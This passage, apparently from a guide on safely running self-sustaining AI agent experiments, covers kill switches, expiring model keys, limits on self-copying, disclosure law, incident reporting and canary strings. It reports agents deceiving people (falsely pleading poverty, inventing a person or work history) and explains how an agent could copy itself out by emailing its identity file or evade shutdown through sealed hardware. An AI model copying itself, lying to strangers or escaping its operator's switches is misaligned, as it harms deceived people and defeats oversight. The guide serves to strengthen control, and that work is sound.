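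| 4. Limited live access | Strangers, within daily caps | The run ends on a date set in advance |

If the operator changes the model, the agent should return to stage 1.

Money, credentials, computing and network access should each have their own off switch, in accounts that the agent can't manage. If either of two switches is enough to end a run, and each fails 5% of the time independently of the other, both fail in only $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of cases. But if both depend on the same password, the second adds almost nothing. Anthropic advises keeping the keys to the model outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can use the model through a relay but can't give the keys to anyone.

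The stop control and the logs should be on a machine that the agent can't reach, and the logging system should not let the agent alter old entries. A stop control can fail, as OpenAI's did, so it is safer if the run also ends by default. For example, the operator can issue a model key that expires after 12 hours and renew it by hand, so that if everything else fails, the agent loses access to the model when the key expires.

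It is hard to stop an agent from copying itself, because the files that OpenClaw puts into an agent's prompt come to at most 60,000 characters, which fit in a single email. A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights of a model that runs on the operator's own machine, since these take up many gigabytes, but it can't stop the agent from sending out an identity file. The operator can still control whether the copy runs, because a copy with no model key, server or money of its own can't run. The operator should therefore block services that rent out computing, and never let the agent hold a wallet that it alone controls. Sealed hardware of the kind Spore.fun uses weakens this control, because it can leave the operator unable to shut the agent down.

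Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is possible, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. A false statement of fact helped mislead Anthropic's own models. An agent with a survival condition also needs an honest alternative, such as permission to report that it has found no acceptable work. This option weakens the pressure that the experimenter wants to study, so they might leave it out of the first two stages, where the agent can't hurt anyone, and include it in the last two.

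Finally, the operator should write the stopping rules before the run. Alarming behavior is also interesting, so the operator will be tempted to let the run continue. People also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes mistaken correct warnings about flawed training environments for false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good model because the activity stops unless somebody can show that it is harmless.

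### One agent with $600 and an email account

Suppose an operator wants to start an agent the way sami started, with $600, an email account and an instruction to earn a living. The operator sets aside $450 for model calls, enough for 30 days at up to $15 a day, $100 on a prepaid card for purchases, and $50 for refunds to customers. Income goes into the operator's account, and the operator adds it to the agent's balance by hand. This income can extend the run to at most 60 days, and it never raises the daily cap.

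In the simulated stage, the operator can start some runs with $5 left to see how the agent behaves as its money runs low. On the sealed computer, colleagues play customers, including one who offers well-paid but dishonest work and one who hides instructions in an email. The operator can also order the agent to stop while it still has most of its money, a test that no real-money experiment has yet reported. A switch outside the computer ends the run a few minutes later, whatever the agent does.

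The email account is more dangerous than the money. If each waking cost two cents, a budget of $15 a day would pay for 750 wakings. If the agent emailed one new person each time, it would reach 22,500 people in a month without exceeding its budget. A spending cap limits the operator's losses but doesn't protect strangers. A separate limit of five new recipients a day would keep the total to 150 people in that month. It would also make human review possible, since at two minutes per message, reading five would take ten minutes and reading 750 would take 25 hours.

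Each email should state that the sender is an AI agent, name the person responsible and explain how to refuse further contact. The mail server can add this text so that the agent can't leave it out. The reviewer should check any claim about experience, identity or need, because agents in Emergence World falsely pleaded poverty and one of Chopra's agents invented a person.

| Event during the run | What the operator does |
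|---|---|
| The agent claims to be human or invents a work history | Blocks the message and ends the run |
| It tries to open an account, rent a server or send out its own files | Ends the run and cancels every key |
| A recipient asks for no more contact | Blocks that address on the mail server |
| It asks for money by exaggerating its situation | Pauses the run and refunds any payment |
| An alert remains unexplained after 30 minutes | Pauses the run |
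| The balance reaches zero | Ends the run without a top-up and keeps the files |

These rules will probably end some runs early, perhaps over a clumsy sentence in an email. That is acceptable because the operator can repeat the sealed stage as often as needed, and an early ending is itself a result.

### Whether to run them live at all

Some people would object even to the last two stages, because the operator gets the results of a live experiment while strangers who never agreed to take part bear some of the risk. AISI's experience suggests that Chopra was right to keep an agent off the real internet after telling it to make money by any means.

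*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that governments test high-risk agents before release and set a hard ceiling on their agency. The paper measures agency by how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. Experimenters who tell an agent to sustain itself deliberately increase at least its independence and persistence, so these agents would be among the first to reach a ceiling. But nobody has yet shown that the proposed measurement works. It also requires access to a model's internal activity, which operators who rent a closed model don't have.

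Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, and thinks that doing so may one day count as a crime. But Ball opposes a complete ban on such agents, arguing that it would keep law-abiding ones from honest work and push them towards crime. This argument concerns agents that already exist and that nobody controls, so it has little force against a rule for experiments, which an operator can choose not to start.

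The best argument for live experiments is that a simulation contains only what somebody thought to put in it. Masumori and colleagues learned how publishing platforms, fraudsters and bored readers treat an agent, which they could not have learned reliably from a simulation. They learned much less about self-preservation, because they could not isolate the effect of the framing. Agents in simulations often suspect that they are being tested, which is a real weakness of the method, but most of *SurvAIval*'s findings held up despite that suspicion.

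An experimenter testing whether a survival prompt makes agents resist shutdown therefore has no good reason to involve strangers. A live run is easier to justify when the question is about the outside world, such as whether anyone will pay an agent for honest work. Even then, experimenters can answer much of it in the supervised stage, with customers who have given informed consent.

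## What to disclose, and to whom

Customers can give informed consent only if the operator tells them what they are dealing with. The operator also owes information to readers of the results, strangers the agent contacts, and companies and authorities that may have to respond if something goes wrong.

### A headline with the prompt left out

If an agent's system prompt says "You die at a balance of zero. If you run low, write to anyone who might help", and the agent then emails 40 strangers to ask for money, it is carrying out an instruction. The headline "AI agent begs 40 strangers for money to save its own life" omits that instruction. Most readers would assume that the agent thought of this itself, and might call the behaviour emergent. A fairer headline would be "AI agent emails 40 people after its operator tells it to ask for money".

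Leaving out unsuccessful runs can mislead readers just as badly. Suppose an agent begs without being told to in 5% of runs. An operator who makes 20 runs has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of seeing it at least once. If the operator publishes only that run, readers can't tell that the behaviour is rare.

### What readers of the results need

The operator should publish everything the model received on a typical waking, not just a summary, because the scaffold adds instructions that the operator didn't write. Inverted Passion reproduces Chopra's system prompt and first message word for word, so readers can notice the message's confusing statement about the token budget.

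"Default settings" is also too vague, because defaults change. OpenClaw's changed when its developers added the safety section. The operator should name the version and list each change made to it. Masumori and colleagues, for example, don't make clear whether their agents kept the instruction to stop when asked. If an agent can rewrite its identity file, the operator should save a dated copy after every edit.

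Readers also need to know about every run, including those the operator rejected. Chopra left a rejected run in the published traces, so anyone can check why it was rejected, but the post mentions "a few initial exploration runs" without giving the number. Masumori and colleagues left an outage out of their analysis of the agents' activity and marked the gap on their chart.

Researchers should keep a dated log of human help that records what somebody did and whether the agent had asked for it. The charts in the OpenLife paper mark four major changes to the system, which the paper presents as markers in time and not as causes. The paper describes the other help only in general terms. With a full log, a reader could check whether a burst of activity began just after a repair.

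A ledger should list all money in and out and who paid it. The OpenLife paper, for example, describes the budget as a fixed monthly amount in one place and as a single starting balance of $600 in another. The difference matters because an agent whose budget is renewed every month is under much less pressure than one with a single balance to spend. Recording who set each paid task would also settle whether sami's $50 for building a bot was independent income.

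The ledger should also include unpaid work. If an operator spends three hours opening accounts and fixing faults for an agent that then earns $50, the operator has put in $60 of labour at $20 an hour. Publishing the address of a cryptocurrency wallet lets outsiders check the payments, but a payment from the operator's friend can look the same as one from a customer.

Finally, readers need to know what the agent could find out about the experiment. OpenLife's agents knew something about the study they were in, which may have prompted some of what they wrote about themselves. An operator could find an agent's first mention of the project in the traces and report its date, because what the agent wrote about itself before then is better evidence than what it wrote afterwards.

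### What EU law requires when an agent meets a stranger

The European Union's AI Act has the most directly relevant rules. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explicitly includes AI agents and requires this disclosure from the start of the first interaction.

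An agent doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI if this is already obvious. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission's guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The guidelines also expect an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will meet people, it should build the disclosure into the agent's design and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it might be dealing with a person.

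*Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists "I am a digital assistant" among the notices that are too vague. It also rejects a notice hidden in the terms of use. An agent that signs its emails "artificial life" and names no operator would probably be too vague about both what it is and who is responsible for it.

The EU has delayed parts of the Act, but not this duty. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that it postponed rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The law also gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. That grace period has ended. A related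 duty, to make watermark detection work across systems, starts on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

Which hobbyists these rules cover is less clear. The Act excludes people who merely use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission considers an activity professional if it brings the person a regular economic benefit, so telling an agent to earn its living could take its operator out of the exclusion, though an occasional $5 sale probably would not count as regular. Somebody who builds an agent and releases it under their own name may also count as a provider, not just a user. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it is unclear whether this covers an agent that sells books to strangers.

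The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, although Mishcon de Reya notes that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself to bring a provider under the Act. An operator who lets an agent email anyone in the world can easily foresee that some recipients will be in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though authorities can take a small company's size into account.

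Another duty may apply to an agent's blog. Anyone who uses the system professionally must label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as politics, science or the economy, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or exercised editorial control.

Operators not covered by these rules should still disclose, because adding a footer that names the AI and its operator takes almost no effort. The footer does prevent the experimenter from seeing whether the agent would have identified itself without one. Colleagues can test that by playing customers on the sealed computer, which avoids deceiving a stranger.

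### An identity number for every agent

A name in an email footer is useful only if it is true. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, proposes giving each agent a persistent identifier, like a US Social Security number, so that others can trace its actions to somebody responsible. When an agent orders a product or contacts a business, everyone involved could see whose agent it is. Its human user would need an identifier too.

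Ball would preserve anonymity for human speech. Social-media users could prove they are human without revealing their identities, but nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing power. Agents with no human owner would also have identifiers. Those that committed crimes could lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep trading.

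Deciding what the number should identify is difficult. Ball suggests either the individual agent or its model family. If the number identifies the model family, enough crimes by agents based on one model could get all ownerless agents based on it blacklisted. Ball thinks this might give AI systems that help build their successors a reason to align them well. But it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and an agent could escape the blacklist by switching models. Identifying the individual agent avoids these problems, but the system then needs a rule for whether a copy keeps the number when an automaton copies its files to a second server.

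Nobody has built such a system, and Ball doubts that the American public would trust a federal one. Such a system would also do little about operators who avoid registering, unless cloud companies and payment services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

Even with an identifier, it may be hard to decide who should pay for the harm. Qu and colleagues point out that courts currently hold developers, deployers or operators liable, but that tracing harm to one of them becomes harder after an agent has rewritten its methods and produced offspring. They consider giving such agents a limited legal status, which would let people sue them or require them to carry insurance, but worry that people would use this status to escape liability. They prefer to make the agent's own funds available for compensation while keeping the people who enabled or profited from it liable.

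An experimenter can provide some of this traceability now by publishing a page that lists the agent's accounts and wallets, names the operator and gives a contact address. Each account can link to that page. The page should stay up after the experiment ends, since someone may discover a problem months later.

### Incident reports, and why hobbyists rarely have to file them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An agent on OpenClaw's default heartbeat wakes every 30 minutes,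 so it would wake 144 times within New York's 72-hour deadline and 720 times within California's 15-day one.

These duties apply to all frontier developers. SB 53 places further obligations, such as publishing a safety framework, on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a similar division in New York.

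SB 53 doesn't cover hobbyists, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A single chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Running an agent on somebody else's model doesn't count as training it.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. SB 53 covers these four cases:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
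- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An agent that deceives its hobbyist operator, or invents a work history to get a freelance job, would not meet the last definition, because it is not deceiving the model's developer. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives much the same definitions for New York. The incidents that survival experiments are most likely to produce therefore mostly fall outside both laws, even if a large company runs the experiment.

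Anyone may still file a report voluntarily. The California emergency services office (Cal OES) has a page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a confidential portal open to the public, and New York's law provides for a similar channel. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public. The portal is also meant for critical incidents, so it is poorly suited to reporting a few unwanted emails.

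Other operators will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain their contents through records requests, though from 2027 the office will publish a report on the incidents. An operator who wants others to avoid the same mistake has to publish an account of it. Anyone can also submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

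Contracts cover some of what these laws leave out. People who rent a model accept the provider's usage policy, which generally prohibits fraud and harmful deception. Social networks and marketplaces also have rules about automated accounts. A company that finds a breach can close the account, which may stop an agent faster than any authority could. But an agent such as OpenLife's nyx, which runs on a local machine, has no model provider watching its requests.

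After an incident, the operator should stop the agent and then tell the people it affected, since they may need to change a password or cancel a payment. The operator should also tell the model's provider and the platform the same day, so they can look for other agents doing the same thing. California's form is a reasonable template. It has fields for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. A hobbyist should replace the last item with the model's version, the full prompt, the relevant part of the trace, and confirmation that the agent's keys no longer work.

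### What to release and what to hold back

Chopra published full traces, and Conway Research published Automaton's code. Masumori and colleagues have kept OpenLife's full code private because they think releasing the code of live, self-modifying agents would raise security and misuse concerns.

Chopra had the easiest decision because every client and website in the runs was simulated, so the traces contained no stranger's private messages. OpenLife's roughly 70,000 turns include dealings with real people, and its operators would have to remove names, addresses and access keys before publishing them. Checking that many turns takes a lot of work, and one missed key could let somebody take over an account. The operators could instead release a random sample of checked turns and let a few outside researchers examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

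Conway's release let outsiders read the automatons' constitution and see that the scaffold, not the model, switches to saving money. It also gave everyone a working program for agents that pay their own bills and copy themselves. Other developers have copied the program, and Conway can't withdraw those copies. Keeping code private prevents such copying, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment or checking whether a background process prompted a supposedly spontaneous action.

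Researchers have much less reason to withhold prompts than code. Anyone can write "earn money or die" in a minute, so hiding that sentence protects nobody, and readers can't interpret the results without it. But a tool that moves an agent to a new server or opens accounts automatically would save a malicious user real work, and readers can understand most results from a description of the tool. A sensible default is to publish prompts and settings in full, traces with private data removed, and the scaffold without the parts that copy the agent or obtain resources.

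### Transcripts as training data

Published traces may also end up in the training data of later models. Text about AI can influence how models behave, so a large collection of transcripts in which agents lie to stay alive could teach some of that behaviour. More immediately, a model trained on the phrase "Good morning agent 41,000" may recognise the test the next time somebody runs it. Chopra's agents suspected a simulation even without such a clue.

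A canary string, a long random sequence that authors add to a document to mark it as unsuitable for training, can reduce both problems. Developers can search their data for known strings and remove files that contain them. Makers of AI benchmarks have long used such strings to keep test questions out of training data.

The string can also reveal that a developer did not filter the data. Suppose that it has 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A researcher gives a model the first 16 and asks for the rest. The chance of guessing them correctly is

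$$\frac{1}{16^{16}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20},$$

so a correct answer is nearly conclusive evidence that the model has seen the string. A wrong answer proves little, because a model can learn from a document without memorising a random sequence in it. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model read the transcripts, since somebody may have copied the string elsewhere.

A canary string works only if developers look for it and people keep it with the text. It belongs in every file, because a web scraper may save each file separately. Journalists and bloggers will still quote the most dramatic lines without it. Inverted Passion's post quotes the prompt and the agent's line about dying honest, and mentions no canary string.

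Marking every transcript spares the operator from sorting the runs by how they want future models to act. Marking only those in which an agent behaved badly might help, since stories about well-behaved AI seem to improve models, but it would require that sorting, and the operator could easily start publishing the flattering runs more prominently. The operator can also put the files in an encrypted archive and print the password beside the download link. Most programs that collect training data won't open the archive, while a human reader needs only a few extra seconds.
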